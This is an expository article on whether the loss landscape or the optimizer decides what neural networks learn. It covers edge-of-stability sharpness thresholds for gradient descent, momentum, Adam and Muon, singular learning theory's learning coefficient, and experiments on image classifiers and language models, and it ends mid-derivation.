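# Edge of stability and optimizer dependence: does the loss landscape or the training process decide what a neural network learns?

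## The question, and the two accounts of what training finds

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the loss is a number that measures how far off the outputs are. The training loss is the average error over the examples used in training, while the population loss is the average over everything the same data source could produce. The loss landscape is the surface that either loss forms over the space of all possible weights, which has millions or billions of dimensions.

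A large network can reach almost the same low loss at a huge number of points in its loss landscape. Networks at different points may agree on every training example and still respond differently to a new one, so it matters which point training reaches. Researchers explain this outcome in two ways. Geometry-first accounts explain it by the shape of the landscape, especially the size of the low-loss region around each solution. Dynamics-first accounts explain it by the training procedure, meaning the algorithm, its settings and the path it takes.

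Measurements of training have challenged the geometric account. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, tends to hold the steepest curvature of the loss near two divided by the learning rate. They called this regime the edge of stability. Other algorithms, run on the same network and data, end at different points in the landscape. The loss does not depend on the learning rate or the algorithm, so the landscape is the same in all these cases. Do these findings refute the geometric account, or does training only choose among regions that the geometry already ranks?

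### Training algorithms and curvature

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Gradient descent takes a small step against the gradient, recomputes it, and repeats. The step size, written η, is the learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient from every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch, which takes far less computation and makes each step noisy.

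Most other algorithms process the gradient before using it. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the update rules for SGD, Adam and Muon, and *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for momentum. Here g is the gradient, and G is the same gradient arranged as a matrix for one layer's weights W.

| Algorithm | One step |
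|---|---|
| Gradient descent, SGD | w ← w − ηg |
| SGD with momentum | m ← μm + g, then w ← w − ηm |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², then w ← w − ηm / (√v + δ) |
| Muon | M ← βM + (1 − β)G, factored as M = UΣVᵀ, then W ← W − ηUVᵀ |

Momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, so steps grow when gradients keep pointing the same way. Adam also tracks the typical size of each weight's gradient and divides by it, which gives weights with small gradients relatively larger steps. (The table omits a correction to Adam's averages in early training; δ only prevents division by zero.) Muon works on whole matrices. The factorization splits M into directions, U and V, and their strengths, Σ. Muon discards the strengths and takes an equal-sized step along every direction present. According to *On MUON optimization* (2026), the top-scoring language models whose developers have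 disclosed the optimizer all use Muon, a Muon variant, or AdamW, which is Adam plus a steady shrinking of the weights.

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It describes how the loss bends near a point w: for a small displacement d, L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½dᵀHd. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Cohen and colleagues use "sharpness" strictly for the largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most steeply. If an eigenvalue is zero, the loss does not bend in that direction, at least to second order.

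### Why a large network has many solutions

Some solutions have different weights but compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, and a layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry and a continuous one found in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU neuron by any positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number also leaves the function unchanged, so a single solution becomes a curve of solutions.

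In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Simsek and colleagues (2021) considered a network just wide enough to reach zero loss, whose minima are isolated points that differ only in the order of the neurons. Adding one neuron to each layer is enough to join all these minima into a single connected set. The low-loss set of a large network, meaning all weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum, is therefore better pictured as a web of intersecting surfaces than as separate pits.

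The choice among points of the web matters because large networks can fit the same data with different functions. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes two results on this: large networks reach zero training error even when researchers replace the labels with noise, and a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n points in d dimensions. A network with that much freedom can match the training examples perfectly and give almost any output on other inputs. The training loss is equal across these solutions, so it cannot explain why trained networks usually do well on new data.

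### The geometry-first account

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters, gives the geometric account its most exact form. Its central quantity describes how fast the room around a solution shrinks as one becomes stricter about the loss. Take a solution w* of the population loss, a small ball around it and a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in that ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the learning coefficient λ as the exponent in

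V(ε) ∝ ε^λ as ε → 0,

apart from a logarithmic factor that some landscapes add. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so that near-optimal settings are more plentiful. Such a solution is more degenerate: there are more ways to move the weights while hardly changing the loss.

Two landscapes with two weights each show how much λ can vary. For L = w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so λ = 1. For L = w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss is zero along both axes. At a given w₂, the loss stays below ε as long as |w₁| is less than √ε / w₂², and once |w₂| falls below ε^(1/4), this holds for every w₁ in the square. Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. When the tolerance ε drops from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the disc's area shrinks by a factor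 of 10,000, while the area of the region around the axes shrinks by a factor of only about 10, from 0.76 to 0.08.

The landscape w₁²w₂⁴ also contains solutions with equal loss but different λ. Everywhere on the line w₂ = 0, λ is 1/4. On the line w₁ = 0, away from the crossing, λ is 1/2, because w₂⁴ is close to a positive constant and only the square of w₁ matters. Sharpness on this line equals 2w₂⁴, so it varies from point to point while λ stays the same. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who applies the theory to deep learning, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that in simple cases, where the loss looks like a sum of k squares, λ is k/2. A model with ten weights, two of which don't affect the loss, therefore has λ = 4 rather than 5.

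The step from volume to learning runs through Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a spread of probability over all weight settings, and reweights each setting by how well it predicts n examples. The result is the posterior. The posterior weight of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

with L the average loss per example at the solution. The second term comes straight from the volume. Because the posterior counts any excess loss n times over, only settings within roughly 1/n of the best loss keep much weight. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n.

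Suppose a crude solution has loss 0.11 and λ = 10, and an accurate one has loss 0.10 and λ = 50. The solution with the lower free energy has more posterior weight.

| Examples, n | F of the crude solution | F of the accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 + 69 = 179 | 100 + 345 = 445 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 + 92 = 1,192 | 1,000 + 461 = 1,461 |
| 100,000 | 11,000 + 115 = 11,115 | 10,000 + 576 = 10,576 |

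With little data, the crude solution has more posterior weight because its λ is lower. The accurate one overtakes it at a little under 43,000 examples, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the λ term only with log n. If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the one with the lower λ stays ahead however much data there is, and a λ lower by 1 gives it about n times as much posterior weight. The geometry-first account relies on this ranking.

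For the formula to hold, Levine's statement of Watanabe's theorem requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its own power series, and the model to be able to represent the true source of the data exactly. Strictly speaking, ReLU networks fail the first condition. The formula is also a limit for large n, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with a realistic amount of data the error for a high-dimensional network could be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of weights.

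### From a posterior to a training run

The larger difficulty is that nobody trains a large network by computing a posterior, which has no starting point, path or learning rate. Levine writes that "Watanabe's theorem is Bayesian; gradient descent is not," and lists the connection between them as an open problem.

On the landscape w₁²w₂⁴, gradient descent with very small steps keeps 2w₁² − w₂² constant, so its starting point alone decides where it ends. From (1, 0.5) it arrives at about (0.94, 0), where λ is 1/4. From (0.5, 1) it arrives at about (0, 0.71), where λ is 1/2, and it stops there because the gradient is zero. The plentiful near-optimal settings around the line w₂ = 0 have no influence on this second run.

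Gradient noise can make SGD behave approximately like a sampler from a tempered posterior, which weighs the loss more or less heavily than the ordinary posterior does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists assumptions under which this holds: the batches are random and much smaller than the dataset, and the gradient noise varies slowly across parameter space. The match also depends on SGD's settings, which Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) had to tune in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* to bring its long-run distribution close to the posterior. The Bayesian analogy is weakest for full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise and shows the edge of stability most clearly.

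The best theoretical support for a pull toward low λ comes from Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. Larsson sees little a priori reason to expect SGD to prefer degenerate solutions, but derives a mechanism by which it might. The model is gradient descent plus random noise of equal strength in all directions, started on the set where the loss is zero, with a learning rate close to zero. For the landscape w₁²w₂⁴, Larsson's calculation implies that a run on the line w₁ = 0 drifts toward the crossing, passes onto the line w₂ = 0 and never leaves it. In general, the process should move to progressively lower λ, as far as it can by moving continuously through the zero-loss set. Larsson identifies this limiting behavior but does not prove that the process converges to it. The analysis covers only analytic losses and assumes noise that is equal in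 all directions, which real SGD does not have. It also concerns the training loss on a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's ranking concerns the population loss.

### The dynamics-first account

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, make the fullest case for the other account. The loss of a neural network has many minima, so different optimizers follow different paths and can arrive at solutions that differ in kind. With a single minimum, the optimizer could affect only how fast training reached it. They also argue that the optimizer changes which functions a network can learn in practice, so looking only at what the architecture could express in principle may mislead. In one demonstration, small networks started from the same weights and learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn. The network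 trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact, ended with a more compact internal representation than those trained with SGD or AdamW and performed better across the three tasks. They present such examples as closer to thought experiments than to methodological contributions.

Theorists call this kind of preference implicit bias or implicit regularization. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as the selection of one data-fitting solution by the path that optimization takes. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, explains that the loss determines the landscape, while the optimizer determines the direction training takes at each point on it.

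The architecture, data and loss together determine the loss landscape. Changing the optimizer while keeping these fixed changes the solution, so something other than the landscape must make the difference. Optimizer dependence therefore looks like evidence against the geometric account, but what it refutes depends on how much that account claims.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong geometric claim is that the loss landscape alone determines what training finds, so someone who knew its shape perfectly could predict the result without knowing which optimizer was used. The weak claim is that the landscape ranks regions and training selects among them within its own limits. One well-controlled case of optimizer dependence is enough to refute the strong claim. The weak claim implies some dependence, leaving open what form it takes.

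Few people defend the strong claim as stated. Murfet, a defender of the geometric program, told Filan that carrying the Bayesian picture over to SGD is "not a theoretically justified step at this point" but a prediction to check by experiment. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise calls the theory only "conjecturally related" to SGD training. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) make something close to the weak claim in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They compared how often SGD finds a given function with how often random weights that fit the data produce it. They concluded that the random-weight probability is the "first order" determinant of which functions SGD finds, and that the optimizer and its settings cause "second order" differences. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), the optimizer's bias matters when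 there are few examples, and volume becomes the main influence as the number of examples grows.

Joar Skalse co-authored the Mingard paper but criticizes singular learning theory. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* argues that a low λ does not necessarily mean a simple function, and sketches a 15-parameter model of polynomials in which a needlessly complicated polynomial is meant to have the lowest λ. A commenter replied that λ measures how complex something is to represent within a given model and was never meant as a model-free measure of simplicity. Skalse does not object to the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD, reasoning that the two behave similarly in experiments and that changing the optimizer usually matters much less than changing the architecture. So one can reject λ as an explanation of why networks generalize and still think that volume largely decides what training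 finds. Pascanu and colleagues dispute the claim about volume.

Training can relate to a geometric ranking in three ways, and they have very different consequences for the weak claim.

An **override** occurs when training reaches a lower-ranked solution even though a higher-ranked one with equal loss exists. To show an override, an experiment needs two solutions with matching loss, a measurement of λ or volume at each, and runs that reliably end at the lower-ranked one. Showing that two optimizers reach different solutions is not enough, because the solutions' losses or ranks may not have been compared. If overrides were common, the ranking would explain little.

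In a **tie-break**, training determines which of several solutions with the same geometric rank the network reaches. In the landscape w₁²w₂⁴, starting from (1, 0.5) leads to one point on the line w₂ = 0, and starting from (0.8, 0.5) leads to another with the same λ. In a real network, the evidence for a tie-break would be solutions whose loss and measured rank agree within error but which differ in other ways, perhaps ones that matter a good deal to a user. Such a result would be consistent with the ranking, but the ranking would not explain the difference.

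A **restriction** limits the region within which the ranking applies. The edge of stability is the natural candidate, because Cohen and colleagues describe the learning rate as constraining sharpness. If that is right, a large learning rate rules out the sharp parts of the low-loss set, but geometry may still decide among the rest. Evidence for a restriction would be that training finds the higher-ranked solutions inside the permitted region, and that changing the limit shifts the outcome in the predicted direction.

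Allowing restrictions could also make the weak claim empty. The run from (0.5, 1) to (0, 0.71) looks like an override, since a solution with lower λ and the same loss exists and a path of zero loss leads to it. A defender of the weak claim could instead call it a restriction, arguing that the starting point confined the run to one side of the landscape. Any override can be reclassified this way if the defender may choose the region after seeing where training went. The weak claim is testable only if its defenders specify the region beforehand, by a rule that does not refer to the outcome, such as a ceiling on sharpness, a maximum distance from the start, or the absence of a loss barrier along the way.

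## Measurements of sharpness during training

If a large learning rate rules out the sharp parts of the low-loss set, sharpness should stop rising at a level predictable from the learning rate. Researchers can test this by recording sharpness as a network trains. They can calculate the expected level from the simplest curved loss, a parabola.

### The threshold for a quadratic loss

The loss L(x) = ½ax² has curvature a everywhere and its minimum at zero. Its gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves x to x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x. If ηa is below 1, x approaches the minimum from one side. If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. If a exceeds 2/η, the multiplier 1 − ηa is below −1, and x swings from side to side with growing amplitude.

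With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so training diverges if the loss curves too sharply along even one of them. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic loss whose Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and 1.

| Learning rate η | Threshold 2/η | Multiplier, steep direction | Multiplier, shallow direction | Steep-direction error after 20 steps |
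|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 22.2 | −0.8 | 0.91 | about 1% of its starting size |
| 0.11 | 18.2 | −1.2 | 0.89 | about 38 times its starting size |

Near any point, a quadratic function approximates a neural network's loss. If the sharpness there is above 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on the quadratic, but we need experiments to find out what it does on the real loss.

### Full-batch gradient descent

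In their main experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. They trained it with two losses, mean squared error and cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Their first learning rate, 2/600, was so small that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. With mean squared error, the sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose until training ended. They named this tendency to rise "progressive sharpening".

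At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. Once the sharpness reached it, the weights began to swing along the direction of greatest curvature with growing amplitude, as the quadratic model predicts. The swings were too small to affect the loss much for about 215 steps, and then the loss spiked. The run would have diverged on a quadratic loss, but here the loss resumed falling, though unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at 200 or slightly above. To measure how badly the quadratic model fails at this stage, the real loss was replaced with its quadratic approximation partway through several runs. The two loss curves nearly coincided before the sharpness reached the threshold, but afterwards the approximate run quickly diverged.

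Sharpness could plateau because the learning rate is holding it down, or because training has reached a part of the landscape with nothing sharper ahead. In their most direct test of these explanations, Cohen and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 2/200 until the sharpness leveled off, then cut the learning rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only near the new threshold of 300. They repeated the test on a fully connected and a convolutional network with both losses, and each time the sharpness rose after the cut until it reached the new threshold or training finished. The weights and the landscape were the same just before and just after the cut, so the learning rate must have been holding the sharpness down.

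They also compared these runs with gradient flow, the path that gradient descent would follow if its steps were infinitely small. For many networks, runs at different learning rates stayed close to this path until the sharpness reached 2/η, then left it. In these cases, the landscape and the starting weights determine the early path, and the learning rate determines where the run leaves it. But a Transformer, a 20-layer linear network and some ReLU networks began drifting from the path as soon as training started.

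The size of the restriction depends on how far the sharpness would otherwise rise. For a VGG, a common image classifier, with batch normalization (a rescaling of each layer's signals), the sharpness rose along the gradient-flow path from 6.4 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would take a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. The same network finished training in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is 12.5, about 1/180 of the gradient-flow peak. For a VGG without batch normalization, the sharpness had already risen from 0.64 to 2,462 when the network classified only 37% of the training images correctly. Cohen and colleagues stopped there because going further along the path would have taken too much computation.

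### Where the pattern weakens

With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training. The curvature depends both on how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights and on how much the loss curves as the outputs change. For a task with two classes, the second factor is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. It equals 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. Late in training, the network becomes more confident about examples it already classifies correctly, and the second factor shrinks faster than the first grows. A low final sharpness may therefore reflect confidence, so it is risky to compare the sharpness of two networks that stopped at different losses.

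Progressive sharpening is also weaker in wide networks, in shallow ones and on small or easy datasets. Cohen and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 1,024 units, with five random starts at each width, and found that narrower networks sharpened more. The effect of difficulty is clearest in a toy task, where a small network had to fit 20 points on a polynomial. The sharpness rose by a factor of 1.2 for a polynomial of degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. When the sharpness rises only a little, it may never reach the threshold even at a reasonably high learning rate, and the restriction then has no effect.

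In some networks with ReLU units, the sharpness levels off slightly below 2/η. With batch normalization and a very small learning rate, the sharpness at the iterates can also settle below 2/η, even though it reaches 2/η between consecutive iterates.

### Momentum and Adam

Exactly at the threshold, the error on a quadratic loss changes sign at every step without growing or shrinking. For gradient descent this means 1 − ηa = −1. With momentum, the error x obeys

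xₜ₊₁ = (1 + μ − ηa)xₜ − μxₜ₋₁,

and inserting an error that alternates between 1 and −1 gives ηa = 2 + 2μ. Momentum raises the limit because the gradients in an oscillation alternate in sign and partly cancel in the running sum. In Nesterov momentum, a variant that computes the gradient at a point further along the current direction of travel, the limit is lower than for gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues tested both kinds on four networks with both losses. The sharpness rose to the predicted limit and then stayed just above it or oscillated around it.

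| Method (full batch) | Quantity that levels off | Predicted limit | Limit when μ or β₁ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | sharpness | 2/η | no momentum |
| Momentum | sharpness | (2 + 2μ)/η | 3.8/η |
| Nesterov momentum | sharpness | (2 + 2μ)/((1 + 2μ)η) | 1.36/η |
| Adam | preconditioned sharpness | (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) | 38/η |

Curvature has to be measured differently for Adam because Adam divides each weight's step by that weight's typical gradient size, √v + δ. A direction whose curvature would destabilize gradient descent may not destabilize Adam if Adam's steps along it are small. For a single weight with curvature a, the relevant quantity is a/(√v + δ). For a whole network, it is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where the preconditioner P is a diagonal matrix of the divisors.

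Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, began with frozen Adam, a simplified version of Adam. They took the preconditioner from partway through an ordinary Adam run and held it fixed while training the same network from scratch. The quadratic analysis applies to frozen Adam, and its preconditioned sharpness leveled off at 38/η as predicted. The preconditioned sharpness of ordinary Adam also leveled off at 38/η across a range of learning rates and on several image classifiers, though at extremely small learning rates it sometimes leveled off below that value.

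The raw sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of H, mostly stopped rising under frozen Adam but kept rising under ordinary Adam. At a small learning rate, ordinary Adam went through a repeating cycle. The preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit, the weights began to oscillate, and the gradients grew. Larger gradients increased v and therefore P, which brought the preconditioned sharpness back below the limit. The oscillation then died down, and the run moved into a sharper region. At a larger learning rate, the run tended to escape to a region where the raw sharpness was also lower. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this ability to move into sharper regions, together with the higher limit from momentum, may explain why Adam is such a forgiving optimizer.

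As a result, Adam can reach sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found this when they compared runs that took the same number of steps to reach a solution. But momentum with a small learning rate reaches sharper solutions than Adam with a large one.

The region that training is restricted to is harder to define for Adam than for gradient descent. For gradient descent, one can say in advance that the region contains all points with sharpness up to about 2/η. For Adam, the limit depends on the preconditioner P, which depends on the run's recent gradients. Two Adam runs with identical settings could reach the same point with different preconditioners, and the point could be stable for one and unstable for the other. A ceiling on raw sharpness is the simplest rule that a defender of the weak geometric claim could fix beforehand, but it does not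 describe where Adam can go.

### Small batches

Under SGD, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value. Cohen and colleagues found that it still rises to about 2/η with large batches, but the smaller the batch, the lower it stays. They also found a sign that SGD adapts to its learning rate and batch size. In a run with learning rate 0.01 and batch size 32, a typical step sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the expected loss. From the same points, a step with batch size 16 or learning rate 0.02 would consistently have raised it, and a step with batch size 64 or learning rate 0.005 would consistently have lowered it.

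Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for a measure of curvature that does settle at 2/η. Each SGD step responds to the loss on one batch, so they measured the curvature of that batch's loss along that batch's gradient. With g_B and H_B for the gradient and Hessian on batch B, and E for the average over random batches, they define

batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[‖g_B‖²].

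In networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there regardless of batch size. The sharpness of the full loss settled below that level, and further below it when batches were smaller. So under SGD, the learning rate and batch size together limit the sharpness of the full loss, but no known formula predicts where it settles.

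A run can oscillate without having reached such a limit. With a constant learning rate, SGD also jitters around a minimum in a flat region because each batch gives a different gradient. Andreyev and Beneventano show that one ratio of curvature and gradient noise is near 2/η in any oscillating run, whatever the cause. They separated the two cases by suddenly raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch. If only noise drives the oscillation, the jitter grows and settles again, but if curvature drives it, the loss shoots up. In their experiments, the loss shot up only if they made the change after batch sharpness had reached 2/η, which suggests that batch sharpness tracks a real limit.

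### Muon and other ways of measuring a step

Gradient descent can be described as choosing, at each step, the move that best balances the predicted fall in the loss against the length of the move. Measuring length differently gives a different algorithm. If length is the largest change in any single weight, every weight moves by the same amount. If length is the spectral norm, which is the most that the matrix of weight changes can stretch any vector of length one, the result is spectral gradient descent, the method underlying Muon.

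*Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) defines a generalized sharpness for any such measure of length as the largest value of dᵀHd over all moves d of length 1. This is the usual sharpness for ordinary length and the preconditioned sharpness for Adam-style rescaling. Across several algorithms and types of network, the generalized sharpness rose and then stayed near 2/η or slightly above. In one test on CIFAR-10, with length measured by the largest single change, the generalized sharpness settled near 2/η while the ordinary sharpness stayed well below it. These values are estimates, because finding the true maximum is computationally intractable for some measures of length, and a search with too few restarts can underestimate it.

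They also prove that the loss falls on a step exactly when D, the average curvature along that step, is below 2/η. If the loss is going up and down, D must be moving above and below 2/η, so its plateau holds, in their words, "almost by definition." The generalized sharpness is a maximum over all directions and could in principle be far above D, so its plateau, unlike D's, is a real finding about the landscape encountered during training.

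For measures of length that do not come from an inner product (ordinary length and Adam's rescaled version both do), crossing 2/η is a weaker sign that training will diverge. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, prove that on a quadratic loss the generalized threshold may be only the first of several. In one two-dimensional example, the first threshold is at a learning rate of 4/3 and the second is at 2. At learning rates between them, the algorithm converges from about a third of the starting directions and diverges from others. With ordinary length, it would diverge from almost every starting point once the learning rate passed the first threshold.

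Muon adds momentum to the spectral method and discards the overall size of the gradient. Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, rewrote Muon as a preconditioned method and used it to train on CIFAR-10. It remained stable above the threshold that bounds Adam and the related method RMSprop. They leave its exact stability limit as an open question, so nobody can yet state the restriction on Muon precisely enough to test it.

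### How closely training follows the threshold

Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimizers, each at five learning rates. They divided the observed sharpness by the predicted limit, so a ratio of 1 means exact agreement. For gradient descent, the median ratio increased with the learning rate, from 0.90 at the lowest to 1.62 at the highest. Momentum, Adam and AdamW stayed close to the prediction, with overall medians between 0.95 and 0.97. AdaGrad, which divides each weight's step by the accumulated size of all its past gradients, deviated most, with a ratio that rose from 1.42 to 21.07 as the learning rate increased tenfold. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues had found AdaGrad close to its predicted limit on a similar task, so its behavior may depend heavily on the settings.

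Lee and Lee propose replacing the largest eigenvalue with the curvature along the update, which removes most of these differences. But their ratio equals 1 exactly when a step leaves the loss unchanged, so it will be near 1 in any run whose loss stays roughly level, much like D in Islamov and colleagues' analysis. The size of the original differences matters more here. For gradient descent, 2/η predicts the sharpness to within a factor of about 1.6, so it is a good guide to where the sharpness stops rising, though the sharpness can exceed it.

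In a second paper, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) studied what happens before a run reaches the threshold. They trained networks from the same initial weights with ten optimizers that differ only in how they combine past gradients, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 7. To make the runs comparable, they multiplied each learning rate by the total weight that the optimizer eventually gives to a single gradient, which is 1/(1 − μ) for momentum with coefficient μ. Plotted against this effective learning rate, the final sharpness and loss from all ten optimizers nearly coincided until the runs approached the threshold.

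On the shared curve, the sharpness rose at intermediate effective learning rates but ended below its starting value at the lowest ones, so progressive sharpening is not universal. At high rates, the sharpness followed the threshold for the particular optimizer. Some of the agreement between optimizers is unsurprising. Every run had 200,000 steps, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ plain SGD covers only 0.02 units of gradient-flow time, too little for differences to build up. The agreement at intermediate rates is more informative because the loss fell substantially there. The curve also had a different shape for each of the three architectures tested. Below the threshold, the landscape and the starting point therefore seem to determine the sharpness, and the choice among these ten optimizers seems to matter little. The comparison did not include Adam or Muon, which rescale the gradient as well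 as averaging it.

### Language models

Computing the largest eigenvalue of a large language model's Hessian usually takes too much computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use a substitute called the critical sharpness. They take the optimizer's proposed update and search for the smallest learning rate η_c at which it would raise the loss. The critical sharpness is 2/η_c, and estimating it usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. It measures curvature along the update, so it can be well below the largest eigenvalue. In small networks trained on the full dataset, the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early in training, while the largest eigenvalue was already rising, and then jumped to the threshold.

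They trained GPT-style language models with AdamW at three learning rates and recorded both measures. AdamW steadily shrinks the weights, with strength γ, which changes the predicted limit to (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁). The change is tiny in practice, because γ = 0.1 is small compared with 2/η, which is about 6,667 when η = 0.0003. The preconditioned sharpness fell while the learning rate warmed up, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant and rose when the rate decayed. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues had seen the same fall during warmup in Transformers trained to translate from English to German. These runs extend the 2021 experiment, which cut the learning rate, to language tasks and to both increases and decreases in the rate.

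Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness in a larger model, using saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The sharpness fell rapidly early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training (4 trillion tokens of text) and a further stage (50 billion tokens). This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a language model of practical size. It does not establish that the model was at its limit, because the learning rate was falling for nearly the whole period, which raised the limit. The sharpness could have risen while staying at the limit or well below it. Runs at different constant learning rates would distinguish these cases, but the public checkpoints follow a single schedule.

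### From sharpness to the learned function

Given the learning rate and the optimizer, one can often predict roughly where some measure of curvature will stop rising during training. But measurements of curvature cannot show that networks trained at different learning rates have learned different functions. Suppose a model with two weights multiplies its input by w₁w₂, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Every point with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum and computes the same function, but the sharpness there is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the stability threshold 2/η is 20, so gradient descent can settle at the first point but not the second. The learning rate here affects which weights training reaches but not the function they compute. In real networks, rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron can likewise change the sharpness without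 changing the function.

One also cannot tell from the sharpness how a restriction relates to the geometric ranking. In this example, λ is 1/2 at every minimum, so the learning rate affects only which of the equally ranked solutions training reaches. In the earlier landscape w₁²w₂⁴, a ceiling on sharpness can exclude the outer parts of the line w₁ = 0, where λ is 1/2, but no part of the line w₂ = 0, where the sharpness is zero and λ is 1/4. The restriction therefore favors the higher-ranked solutions in that landscape. In a real network, one would have to measure both λ and sharpness to know which case applies. Measuring only sharpness, one could miss a case where the restriction overrides the ranking.

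The link between sharpness and performance on new data is also uncertain. Cohen and colleagues "do not claim that this quantity has any connection to generalization," and Kalra and colleagues describe the evidence from other work as mixed. Čović and colleagues found that, within each optimizer, sharper networks tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance. The correlations were between 0.45 and 0.69, which would account for between a fifth and a half of the variation in the gap. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues found that Adam runs with higher learning rates ended at flatter solutions and generalized better. But the learning rate affects much besides sharpness, so the better test results may have another cause.

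## Theory of how gradient descent holds sharpness at its limit

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In a neural network, the sharpness falls back and training continues, so something that the quadratic approximation leaves out must reduce the sharpness. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) traced this effect to the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the loss.

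### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

A loss with two weights, x and s, is enough to show the mechanism:

L(x, s) = ½sx² − αs.

This loss is a valley whose floor runs along x = 0. The weight s is the curvature across the valley, and the floor slopes down toward larger s at rate α. The valley therefore narrows as gradient descent moves downhill, which is a simple form of progressive sharpening. The slope of the loss in the s direction is ½x² − α. On the floor it equals −α, so gradient descent increases s. Away from the floor, the x² term opposes this increase. Because x² is positive on both sides of the valley, its effect doesn't cancel when gradient descent jumps from one side to the other. Once |x| exceeds √(2α), the slope is positive and gradient descent decreases s. The term ½sx² is cubic because s is itself a weight. A quadratic approximation misses this effect because its curvature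 is fixed.

Let y = s − 2/η be the excess of the curvature over the threshold. One step of gradient descent gives

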